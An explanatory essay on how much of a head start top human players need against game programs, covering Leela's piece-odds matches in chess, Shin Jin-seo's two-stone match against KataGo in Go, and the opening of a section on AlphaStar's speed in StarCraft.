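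Chess programs were weaker than serious players for most of those decades. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's later book, reports that by 1977, two decades before Deep Blue's win, computers were already better than all but the top 5% of people. Kasparov thinks matches between top players and machines were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because the machines went so quickly from too weak to too strong. In Go, AlphaGo went from beating a 2-dan professional to beating the world's top-ranked player in 19 months.

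This history modestly supports the every-game reading. Long human superiority in a game doesn't show that it will last, since humans had also long been superior at chess and Go until shortly before programs overtook them. But two cases are not enough to predict how long programs would take to overtake humans in a third game, and both games attracted unusual amounts of research.

### Whether a human still adds anything to an engine

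Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners. In 1998 he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a chess program during the game. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the programs had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics, leaving both players to concentrate on strategy.

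In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, which beat Adams decisively that year, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs won the event with three computers, beating grandmasters who had better hardware. Kasparov credits their skill at directing the programs to analyze the right positions very deeply.

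The result is good evidence that people could still help in 2005, but the best engines were only just passing the best humans that year. A grandmaster who is roughly as strong as the engine will often see something it has missed. When the engine is hundreds of points stronger, a human who prefers a different move will usually be wrong, so a team does better if the human usually plays the engine's move.

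Correspondence chess is a natural place to look for what humans can still contribute. Players have days for each move, the main international federation allows engines, and a patient person can choose which lines the engine should examine for hours. Nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, perhaps because the humans no longer add anything, or perhaps because both sides play so well that even a useful idea rarely wins. A better test would match a person with an engine against the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time. Even if the team won, the claim that machines beat humans on even terms would still hold, because it concerns people who play without a machine's help.

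## How large a head start humans need in chess

Odds matches show how large the engines' lead in chess has become. The world's best players would probably still win a match of slow games against an engine that started without a knight, but in blitz most of them lose even when the engine starts without a rook.

Humans did much better than this as recently as 2022. Since then, volunteers have trained versions of the open-source engine Leela to play from positions it should lose. Most of the figures come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these programs on his home computers. The games are public on Lichess, so anyone can check his scores. His break-even ratings involve more judgement, and he is not a neutral observer, since he also tunes the programs.

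A 3+2 clock gives each player three minutes plus two extra seconds per move. A typical FIDE master is rated about 2300 and a typical international master about 2400, and players must reach 2500 to become grandmasters.

### When a knight was enough

Grandmasters started playing engines at odds soon after the last serious matches on even terms. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the former US champion Joel Benjamin played odds matches against the engine Rybka in 2007 and 2008, and against Komodo, which succeeded Rybka as the top engine, in 2017. Kaufman recalls that around 2015, Komodo and an average grandmaster were about even in blitz when Komodo started without a knight. In classical games, Komodo could barely hold its own at those odds against a player rated 2100.

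*Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four later matches in which the engine started without a knight, all played with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 in 2020. Anthony Wirig beat a newer version, Komodo Dragon, 6–3 in 2021, and Eugene Perelshteyn and Ben Finegold each beat it 4–2 in January 2022. Dragon scored 7 points in its 21 games, so at knight odds it performed about 120 rating points below its opponents. None of these grandmasters could have expected to win even one game from the normal starting position.

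### Why ordinary engines play odds badly

An ordinary engine assumes its opponent will reply as well as it would, so when it starts a knight down, it rates nearly every line as lost and has little basis for choosing among them. Suppose one move leads to a quiet position in which almost any reply wins for the human, and another leads to a complicated position in which only one obscure reply wins. The second move gives the engine a much better chance against a person, but the engine may well choose the first because both lose against perfect play.

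Exchanges cause similar trouble. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four, so the side with less material should usually avoid even trades. An engine that already rates the position as lost may trade anyway. titotal played an ordinary engine of this kind, Stockfish without its queen, and lost only one of ten games.

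### Three remedies

The Leela developers began with a setting called contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that it adjusts the network's estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position to account for the players' strength. The user enters a rating for Leela and the rating gap between Leela and its opponent. If two positions are equally lost, a complicated one that a much stronger player might still win then scores better than a simple one. Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, compares this to telling Leela that its opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the best winning chances. For knight odds, the developers first suggested a rating of 2700 for Leela and a gap of 250.

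Contempt made Leela much more dangerous at odds. It changed how Leela scored positions but not which moves the network suggested first, so the search had to examine at least 10,000 positions before contempt had its intended effect. Leela also played worse as more pieces were removed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network evaluated positions without a bishop as if the bishop were still there, and did not account for the pawn weaknesses caused by its absence.

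The second remedy was to train a network on odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how developers further trained an existing Leela network on games in which Leela, using contempt, played without a knight against a program imitating strong humans. In the forum discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman says that the opponents at first included Maia, a program trained on human games from Lichess. Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, while training one from scratch would have taken millions.

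Kolby McGowan, another developer in the discussion, explains that the two sides never swap colours in these games, so the network learns to play at a disadvantage with one colour and like a human with the other. The search therefore starts with fairly realistic predictions of a person's moves and can look for moves that people tend to answer badly.

Joshi found that Leela played better at odds with more search up to a point and then worse, because the search kept finding better replies for the opponent until Leela was again planning against near-perfect defence. The developers therefore limited Leela to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

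Joshi's solution, search-contempt, treats the two players differently. In positions where Leela is to move, the search works as usual. Where the opponent is to move, it works as usual only until it has visited the position a set number of times, N_scl. It then freezes the number of times it has tried each reply. On every later visit it picks reply a at random, with probability

N_scl(a) / N_scl

where N_scl(a) is the frozen count for that reply. Take N_scl = 10, and suppose the search has tried an obvious recapture seven times, a retreat twice and a quiet defensive move once. If the quiet move refutes Leela's plan, an ordinary search will gradually switch to it. Search-contempt goes on choosing it one time in ten, however long it runs. Extra computing then improves Leela's moves without improving the imagined opponent's to the same degree. With N_scl set to infinity, the method becomes ordinary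 search again.

Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table shows how often Leela won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

If we treat these percentages as expected scores, the difference at 800 positions corresponds to about 160 rating points, close to the 150 points that Joshi says the Leela programs gained against humans online. The best result for search-contempt is about 365 points above the best result for ordinary search, but we shouldn't expect a gain that large against people, because they can learn to avoid a trick that a fixed program may keep falling for.

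The method also makes Leela blunder sometimes, because it assumes weak replies. McGowan says that a later version spends part of its time on ordinary search to catch the worst mistakes. But if Leela searches long enough, it finds the refutations of its own tricks and stops playing them. The developers were still working on this problem in December 2025.

### Knight odds against grandmasters

The table lists the main matches between Leela and strong players. "Queen for a knight" means Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight.

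| Date | Human | Leela's handicap | Clock | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 3+2 and longer | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 4½–3½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | ½–8½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 2–14 |
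| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that Navara, the top Czech player, prepared for his match by playing through more than 250 of Leela's games by hand and set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. Navara won the first two games so easily at 5+3 that he shortened the time control to 3+2 to give Leela more of a chance. He later played two games at 3+1, losing one on time and drawing the other.

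Leela relied on contempt alone in that match, and at 3+2 Navara won four games, drew one and lost one. By December Leela had a network trained for odds. Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, drew four games against it and lost six at the same time control. The two scores differ by about 430 rating points, which is a large improvement in nine months even allowing for the small number of games.

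Liang did better with more time. He drew twice at 8+3, then won one game and drew one at 10+5. Before the match, the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) called him the highest-rated player on record to take knight odds from an engine. It also mentioned an anonymous grandmaster who had lost 4½–5½ to Leela at 20+5.

Lenderman's result looks like an exception. He won only two of 18 games, though he had the same 15+10 clock as the grandmasters who beat Komodo. But Marcogio9 calls the match unofficial, and Kaufman says Lenderman started playing too fast after the first ten games.

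Benjamin's match was the first exhibition at knight odds with a classical clock. He was rated 2473, down from a peak of 2620, and played eight games over three days. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin won two games, Leela won one and five were drawn. Benjamin's wins came in the first two games. After the first day, the organisers let Leela search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it outscored him over the remaining games. Kaufman admits that the improvement may have been a coincidence. Leela also saved a losing endgame in the last game.

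Leela scored 3½ out of 8 at knight odds against a player rated 2473, which gives it a performance rating of about 2430 at those odds. Eight games are too few to establish this with any precision, and the match took place a month before Leela began using search-contempt.

At blitz speed, knight odds were no longer enough even for elite players. Caruana, then second in the world, drew one of nine games and lost the rest. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that players in the world's top 50 scored only 4% in 80 games, with no wins. Nakamura then won his first game, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. He was talking to viewers throughout, but Kaufman notes that he regularly wins online tournaments while doing that.

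### Rook odds and queen for a knight

Nakamura expected an extra rook to make much more difference than an extra knight. It helped, but he still lost seven games, won two and drew five. He had White in eight of the 14 games, although by tradition the side giving odds has White. The Leela developers think the choice of colour is worth about 100 rating points in odds games. Leela had a faster graphics card than in the May match, which Kaufman thinks helped only modestly.

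Nakamura's result was typical. Between February and December 2025, players from the world's top 50 played 59 blitz games against Leela, which started each game without one of its rooks. Most games gave each player three minutes plus two seconds per move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Its opponents' average rating was 2714, and its score against them gave it a performance rating of 2909.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives these blitz figures and the best evidence from slow games. On 29 November 2025, 19 players played Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem, at a time control of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Playing in one room made cheating much harder than it is online, and prize money gave the players a reason to play seriously. Leela ran on one of Kaufman's home computers and played up to 12 games at once, moving at blitz speed.

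Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five, for 22 points. The opponents' average rating was 2166. To find Leela's performance rating, we turn the Elo formula around and ask what rating lead predicts 22 points from 31 games:

d = 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155

Adding this to 2166 gives 2321, the level of a FIDE master. With so few games, luck alone could easily put the figure anywhere from about 2220 to 2460.

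Other features of the event make Leela's true level uncertain. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings, so 2321 may be too low. But players who won at rook odds in the first round moved to knight odds in the second, so Leela did not face some of its most dangerous opponents again at rook odds. Its performance rating was higher against titled players, at 2417. The report's explanation is that Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

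Lichess compares each player's moves with Stockfish's choices and gives an accuracy percentage. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with an accuracy above 90%. A master with an extra rook could play well for most of a long game and still lose through one serious mistake followed by a few small ones.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games at queen-for-knight odds. Players could at first choose a time control of 3+0, 2+1 or 1+2 (minutes per player plus seconds added per move). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman allowed 3+1. Titled players then played more than 400 games at that speed before Xiong, rated over 2700 in blitz, won the prize with a total score of 20–14.

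Xiong had a losing score on his first day. He said his experience playing one-minute games against Leela without its queen had helped a lot. The next best player, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and nobody else came close. Leela's performance rating at 3+1 was about 2580 on the FIDE blitz scale, though several players with higher ratings had also failed.

In a second challenge, which opened on 21 March, Leela played without its two knights at a time control of 3+0. The prize would go to the first player to reach at least ten wins with a winning overall score. Kaufman considered two knights a slightly larger handicap than queen for a knight, but he still expected that only one of the world's best blitz players could win the prize. The international master Kacper Drozdowski had already beaten this version convincingly in test games at 3+1.

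### Why extra time helps the human

A player who starts with an extra piece should win without brilliant moves as long as they avoid serious mistakes, and more time helps them do that. Leela can't gain as much from extra time, because better moves don't bring back the missing piece. In most of these matches it moved within a second or two anyway, since the developers had limited its search.

In the first months of knight-odds games on Lichess, Leela Chess Zero did better against humans in faster games. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* puts its level with knight odds at about 2630 on the FIDE scale in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In games at about 1+1 (one minute per player plus one second per move), Leela won 178, drew two and lost none against players with an average Lichess rating of 2560. The developers concluded that anyone who can beat Leela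 with plenty of time must have a "fair time control", a time limit at which the match would be even.

A few extra seconds per move can matter a great deal. In the queen-for-a-knight challenge, players who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average. A 70-move game at 3+0 allows about 2.6 seconds per move, so one extra second per move gives a player almost 40% more time. At 90+30, a game of that length allows 107 seconds per move.

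Whittington (2026), a chess programmer since 1980, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* that blitz results prove nothing because players make dumb mistakes too easily at that speed. Whittington wanted games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that longer games make cheating harder to detect. He accepted that Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower in slow games, and suggested that a strong grandmaster with 3 minutes plus 1 second per move plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with 30 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

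Whittington is right that a blitz score can't substitute for a classical one, but blitz still takes skill. Grandmasters who lose to Leela at knight odds in blitz would easily beat almost any human under the same conditions, and Xiong succeeded where other strong players failed. Kaufman says that people lose partly because they blunder and partly because Leela gradually outplays them. He thinks that losing at full queen odds usually takes an obvious blunder.

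Another participant in the discussion, Graham Laight, pointed out that a person who played well would always win with an advantage as large as queen for a knight. Leela can therefore draw or win only if the human makes mistakes, even in slow games, where people make fewer of them.

It is difficult to say how many rating points the extra time is worth. Leela's performance at rook odds was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in Jerusalem, and Kaufman concludes that human play differs by about 600 points between those speeds. But the blitz opponents were rated about 550 points higher on average, and Leela's performance in Jerusalem rose with the strength of its opponents, so some of the 600 points may come from the stronger opposition rather than the time control. The developers' earlier rule of thumb, 50 points for each doubling of time, gives only about 230 points for the same change in time control in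 a 70-move game.

### Break-even ratings

The table gives Kaufman's estimates of the rating a human needs for an even match. The blitz figures are from March 2025 and are for 5+3 games, except the queen-for-a-knight figure, which is from March 2026 and covers a mixture of blitz speeds. The classical figures are from after the Jerusalem event.

| Leela's handicap | Blitz (Lichess rating) | Classical, 90+30 (FIDE rating) |
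|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3200 | 2600 |
| Rook | 3050 | 2400 |
| Queen for a knight | 2800 | – |
| Two knights | – | 2000 |
| Queen | 2550 | – |

The columns use different scales. In the queen-for-a-knight challenge, Leela's performance was about 280 points higher on the Lichess blitz scale than on FIDE's, so 3200 on Lichess is roughly 2900 FIDE, a level very few people have ever reached. For a faster classical clock of 45+30, Kaufman adds about 100 points to the figures for a knight and a rook. He adds a similar amount if the players shuffle the back-rank pieces before the game, which makes familiar openings useless.

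There is little evidence for the classical figure for knight odds. Leela played two games at knight odds in Jerusalem and won both, one of them against the highest-rated player there, an international master rated 2463. Kaufman took this as confirmation of the 2600 estimate. But if Leela's level were only 2430, as the Benjamin match suggests, it would still expect to score 45% against that player, so the win is only weak evidence for 2600 over 2430. Leela has improved since it played Benjamin, and 2600 may be right. Even then, a player rated 2800 who receives an extra knight should score about 76% against it.

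The figure of 2000 for two knights is also a guess. Leela's performance rating in the five games at those odds was 1743, or 1813 if a game interrupted by a computer crash counts as a win for Leela. Three of the five games were against players aged 12 or 13, and Kaufman suspects that established adults would need to be stronger.

Someone who needs only a draw, or who has practised against Leela for months, can also do far better than their rating suggests. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a forum member rated about 2080 on Lichess, posted three blitz games in which he drew with Leela at rook odds. He had White, locked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth while Leela failed to break through. Restrepo had played more than 3,400 games against the queen-odds version, so he knew how Leela plays.

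The estimates also suggest different piece values from the usual ones. Chess books usually count a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Kaufman argues that those values describe endgames. For the start of the game, he counts the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, a knight as 3, a bishop as 3.5, a rook as 4 and a queen as 8. The rook's lower value fits Nakamura's discovery that an extra rook helped less than he had expected.

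In December 2024 the developers estimated that each point of material was worth roughly 70 rating points. Kaufman's later blitz figures work out to about 130 rating points per point of material, over the five-point difference between a knight and a queen. Both numbers are well below the 200 rating points per pawn in the Effective Altruism Forum essay. That essay estimated that AlphaZero would play at around 1500 without its queen. On Lichess in 2024, Leela without its queen had a performance rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time control.

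Those were mostly fast games, though. Leela's estimated blitz rating at queen odds is about 2270 on the FIDE scale. Subtracting 500 or 600 points for a classical time control gives about 1700, not far above the essay's figure. This extrapolates beyond the games behind the estimates, but it suggests that a grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time would rarely lose.

The head start that humans need has grown quickly since 2022, mostly because of training and search methods designed for playing from behind against fallible opponents, and partly because of ordinary progress in chess engines. In December 2025 Kaufman reported that in the past year nobody had improved on the network for knight and rook odds, but changes to the search were still bringing large gains. He expected the odds programs to keep improving much faster than engines can in normal chess.

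## How large a head start humans need in Go

The best human Go player needs about two handicap stones to compete with KataGo, even when he has hours to think and the program has seconds. Most professionals need more. Many Go players had expected the gap at the top to be larger. The two-stone estimate depends heavily on the three games Shin played in July 2026, so it is much less certain than the blitz figures for chess.

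### What handicap stones are worth

Black moves first in an even game of Go. Moving first is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi. Under Japanese rules komi is 6.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. In a two-stone game, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White gives up the komi.

antti (2020), in *Table*, a post on a Go website, works out what this is worth. Suppose a komi of 6.5 makes an even game fair, and Black then passes on the first turn. White now has the first move, so a fair game would require White to lose the 6.5 points and Black to receive 6.5 instead. The pass has therefore cost Black 13 points, and an extra move at the start must be worth about 13. A two-stone game gives Black one extra move and also removes White's komi, for a total of 13 + 6.5 = 19.5 points. In general, two stones are worth three times the fair komi, so if the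 fair komi were 6, they would be worth 18.

Each additional stone adds about 13 points under this rule. The table compares the rule with KataGo's 2020 estimates of the komi that would give both sides an equal chance of winning.

| Handicap stones | Rule of thumb | KataGo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.5 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 35 |
| 4 | 45.5 | 51.5 |
| 6 | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| 9 | 110.5 | 122.5 |

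These estimates are rough. For two stones, antti first got 17.9 points by reading KataGo's projected margin from the starting position, then 21.5 by adjusting the komi until the program rated the game even. Reports of Shin's match put the value between 17 and 18.5 points.

A two-stone head start almost decides a game between two strong programs. Lantz, in *go lives*, calls it only a slight advantage, which may be true for club players, who can lose 18 points in one bad fight. According to Segye Ilbo's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*, Shin began with an estimated 99% chance of winning. But such estimates come from programs that learned by playing each other, and they don't allow for the mistakes a human will make over the next hundred moves. KataGo had won practically all its practice games against professionals from that starting position, according to the same report.

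### Two stones before Shin

Go professionals used to argue about how many stones they would need against God, meaning an opponent who never made a mistake. In the forum discussion *Code Name* (2026), a member recalled an answer from Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century. He reportedly said the result would be uncertain with two stones, he would be quite sure of winning with three, and he would bet his life on the game with four. The member was quoting from memory and wasn't certain that Go Seigen said it. Another member remembered professionals claiming they would always win with three stones, or possibly four. These were guesses, since nobody had played an opponent far above the best humans.

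Programs strong enough to test the guess arrived within two years of Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and beat him in 77 moves. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that Ke Jie considered the program his equal at that handicap. Fine Art had won 30 of its 34 two-stone games against professionals since an upgrade a week earlier. That score corresponds to a lead of about 350 rating points even with the handicap, though the games were online and may have been fast.

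Li Qincheng beat Fine Art with a two-stone head start in an exhibition that November. But a participant in the forum discussion *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) noticed that Li apparently still gave White a komi of 7.5 points. If so, his head start was worth about 12 points instead of 19.5. In December 2019 Lee Sedol ended his career with three games against HanDol, a South Korean program. He won one of the two games he played with a two-stone head start and lost the even game.

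KataGo did better against most professionals. Segye Ilbo says that few of them could hold out against it even with three handicap stones, and that some lost with four.

An event called Code Name: BlueSpot tried larger handicaps shortly before Shin's match. Its organisers advertised an open test for 14 April 2026, in which professionals would play a program called GreenSpot for cash, with the handicap changing after each game. By *Code Name*'s tally, the human lost the only game at three stones, won the only game at four, won one of three at five, and won both at six. These results are weak evidence of how large a handicap a top professional needs, because the players were anonymous, the loss at three stones was on time, and each game began with five minutes on the clock, followed by three 30-second overtime periods.

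### The conditions of the Shin–KataGo match

Shin chose the handicap himself. He had ruled out an even game, but he thought three stones would give him the advantage, according to Son, who covered the match for a South Korean newspaper. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his 18 points until the end.

Shin also had much more time than KataGo. He got five hours for each game, followed by overtime at 30 seconds a move, while KataGo was limited to 20 seconds a move throughout. KataGo made about 122 moves in the first game, so it used at most 41 minutes, compared with more than three hours for Shin.

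Even under the limit, KataGo could examine about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. It ran on a dedicated system that the online Go platform Tygem had built with four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model that gamers could buy in 2020. Faster hardware or longer turns would presumably have made KataGo stronger, but nobody ran the match under those conditions, so we don't know by how much. Shin therefore beat KataGo with a handicap of two stones plus a large advantage in time.

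### The three games

KataGo's second move of the first game made a month of Shin's preparation useless. People usually approach Black's stone in the upper right corner or extend along the right side, but KataGo approached from three spaces away. Shin thought the move might have lost the program about a point.

Shin's estimated winning chances stayed at 99% for 70 moves. Then his lead shrank quickly, and at around move 102 he tried to split two groups of White stones and fell behind. KataGo then captured five stones in his lower right corner. When Shin resigned after 245 moves, he had nearly two hours left on his clock and was 28.8 points behind, about 47 points worse than at the start.

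In the second game, Shin reduced the area left to contest by playing out a known corner sequence of more than 50 moves with KataGo. This settled about a quarter of the board without hurting his winning chances. One wrong move in such a sequence can ruin a position, but Shin has studied programs' openings so closely that he is nicknamed "Shin-telligence".

KataGo still reduced Shin's lead to about six points by the middle of the game. Shin then abandoned his plan to avoid fighting and cut a large White group in two. Segye Ilbo reports that the cut raised his lead to eight points but slightly lowered his estimated winning chances, because it made the position more complicated. KataGo counterattacked, and the estimate fell as low as 89%. Shin later said that at one point he had thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points.

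The extra time influenced Shin's decision to cut. He checked the clock first and saw that he had time to spare, and Korea JoongAng Daily quotes him as saying that he wouldn't have made the move if he had been short of time.

KataGo began the third game with a corner move that Shin had often met in practice. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*, he knew a reply that led to familiar positions and gave him a high winning rate. He instead spent two minutes and 25 seconds choosing a different first move. The game had no large battle, and Shin kept most of his lead and won by 11.5 points. His estimated chance of winning never dropped below 95% according to The Korea Times, or 99% according to Kyunghyang Shinmun.

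Shin also didn't just repeat one trick in the third game. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), he told reporters that he hadn't wanted to win in the same way as in the second game.

### What three games can show

Suppose Shin had the same chance, p, of winning each game. He would then win at least two games out of three with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If Shin had a 50% chance of winning each game, he would win half of all matches like this one. At 25% he would win about 16% of them, and at 10% only about 3%. The result is therefore strong evidence that his chance per game was above 10%, but it doesn't show clearly whether he is KataGo's equal at two stones or clearly weaker. If he won games at the rate professionals did against Fine Art in 2018, four in 34, he would win a match like this about 4% of the time.

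Shin says he still "can't say with confidence" that he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones, according to the Korea Times. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that he won no games at that handicap in early practice against a program of similar strength, but started to win more often as he prepared. Before the match, he put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%, according to Chosun Online. In the Korean account, that figure applied only to games that turned into fights, and he gave himself a 60–70% chance if he could reach the endgame.

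Most observers expected less of Shin. Many Go experts said that one win would count as a success, and some analysts suggested he might need a six-stone handicap. By KataGo's estimate, six stones are worth almost 80 points, so the analysts' figure was about 60 points higher than Shin's. The match suggests that six stones is far more than he needs, but it doesn't rule out a similar handicap for an ordinary professional in a fast game.

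A simple calculation also suggested that two stones would be too few. Chosun Online reports that people now rate KataGo about three stones above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, so a player as strong as Lee was then should need more than three stones against KataGo. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, thinks the difference arises because humans have improved by training with programs for ten years. Without that training, he said, even three stones would have been difficult. He is probably right that it has made humans stronger, but the three-stone estimate is informal, and adding up handicaps across different opponents is unreliable.

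After the match, Shin said he would like to try harder conditions. NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* reports that he thought taking two stones and giving back two or three points would be extremely difficult but not impossible. This suggests he believes his break-even handicap is close to two stones.

### Whether KataGo played too safely

Shin's explanation is that KataGo is too perfect. A human who is far behind will try a risky move, hoping the opponent answers it badly. He said KataGo doesn't play such moves because they lower its estimated chance of winning. He thought it sometimes chose simple moves when it should have made the position difficult, and so it lost the last game without a major fight.

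Chess engines used to have the same problem when giving odds, and Leela became much harder to beat once its developers added a contempt setting and trained it against imitations of human players. KataGo has a related setting called playoutDoublingAdvantage. A playout is one step of the program's tree search. At a value of 1, KataGo evaluates positions as if it had twice as many playouts as its opponent, and at 3 as if it had eight times as many. Positive values make it favour moves that a weaker searcher is likely to answer badly.

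In some of KataGo's self-play training games, one copy has up to eight times as many playouts as the other, and the network receives the size of the advantage as an input. The stronger side learns to steer toward positions where a shallow search goes wrong, while the weaker side learns to keep the game simple. Some training games also start with handicap stones. But the opponent is always another copy of KataGo, which soon learns to avoid any trap that works too often, so the training contains very little about which positions people find hard.

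It is unclear whether KataGo used the setting against Shin, because press reports describe the clock and graphics cards but not the program's version or settings. KataGo's *Major PDA/pondering bugfixes, fixed pondering limits*, the release notes for an old version, describe a bug that affected handicap games and those even games where the user had set a nonzero advantage. This implies that the setting turned on automatically in handicap games. If Tygem's version worked the same way, KataGo was already adjusting somewhat for a weaker opponent. A post in the forum thread *KataGo new run* adds that KataGo is "partly but not completely score maximizing", so it can also play for a smaller loss when a gamble might have won.

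The games partly support this explanation. The third fits it well, but in the first KataGo played a slightly inferior move that took Shin out of his preparation, then beat him in a fight, which is what a good handicap player would hope to do. It also counterattacked in the second. Gambling can also backfire, because Shin is normally an aggressive player and will punish many unsound attacks.

Still, if Shin was right that he had less than a 10% chance of winning a fighting game and more than 60% in a quiet one, KataGo should have done much more to start fights. Training a Go program against human-like opponents, as the Leela developers did for chess, could probably make it stronger at handicap games. One forum member wondered whether GreenSpot was such a program. If this training works, two stones is the head start Shin needs against KataGo as it played in July, but he would need more against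 the best handicap program people could build.

### Whether Go has a ceiling just above human play

The best humans may also already play close to perfectly, in which case no program could give them many stones and still win. Go Seigen's supposed answer implies this, and Shin's result is consistent with it.

In the second game, Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and finished 4.5 ahead, so KataGo gained 14 points over about 145 moves by each player, or only about a tenth of a point per move. In the third game, it gained seven points over about 110 moves each. To overcome a two-stone handicap in a game of that length, KataGo would have had to gain about 0.17 points per move, and for three stones about 0.3. Shin may also have given up some points deliberately, since players who are ahead often accept a smaller margin for a safer position. As the first game showed, a human's losses are not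 spread evenly, and one failed attack can lose more points than a hundred small inaccuracies.

A program can have a huge rating lead even if it wins by small margins. Handicap stones measure roughly how many points the stronger player can give away, not how often it wins. If a program won every even game by ten points, its rating lead would be too large to measure, but two stones would still be more than enough to beat it. This is one reason the programs' ratings could rise by more than a thousand points after 2016 without humans needing a much larger head start. In 2018 Ke Jie called Fine Art his equal when he took two stones, and eight years later two stones were enough for Shin.

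That comparison is some evidence for a ceiling, but it has other explanations. The 2018 games may have been played much faster, and Shin in 2026 had trained with programs for several more years than Ke Jie had. If humans and programs improve at the same speed, the handicap will stay the same however much room for improvement is left.

We also can't infer the strength of perfect play from KataGo's level, because nobody can compute perfect play for a full game of Go. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared the program with perfect play on endgame puzzles, which break up into separate parts that an exact solver can handle. Such a solver can't come close to handling the opening and middle game, where KataGo gained most of its points against Shin. KataGo also loses to programs that exploit its misjudgement of certain encircled groups, so it is far from perfect in at least some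 positions. A flawless player might need to give Shin three stones, or perhaps four.

A longer match at the same time control between Shin and a program trained to exploit human mistakes would help distinguish the two explanations. If Shin still scored about half with two stones, a low ceiling would become more plausible. If he needed four stones, KataGo's cautious style would better explain the July result.

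## Whether the StarCraft and Dota wins came from speed

Chess and Go programs don't win by moving the pieces faster. When DeepMind's AlphaStar won the most famous machine victories in StarCraft, it could see more of the map than its opponents and control its army faster and more precisely than a person can. After DeepMind put tighter limits on it, AlphaStar still outranked 99.8% of ranked players but was probably weaker than the best professionals.

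### Why hand speed matters

StarCraft II professionals usually compete one against one. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. They start with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for buildings, soldiers and more workers. Players call this economic side of the game macro and the control of individual units micro. They have to do both in a game of about ten minutes, while also scouting to see what the opponent is building.

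The screen shows only a small part of the map in detail, so players keep moving their view, called the camera, between their bases and their battles. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM), and professionals reach several hundred. Many of those actions achieve nothing, such as clicking again on a unit already selected. Effective actions per minute (EPM) excludes them.

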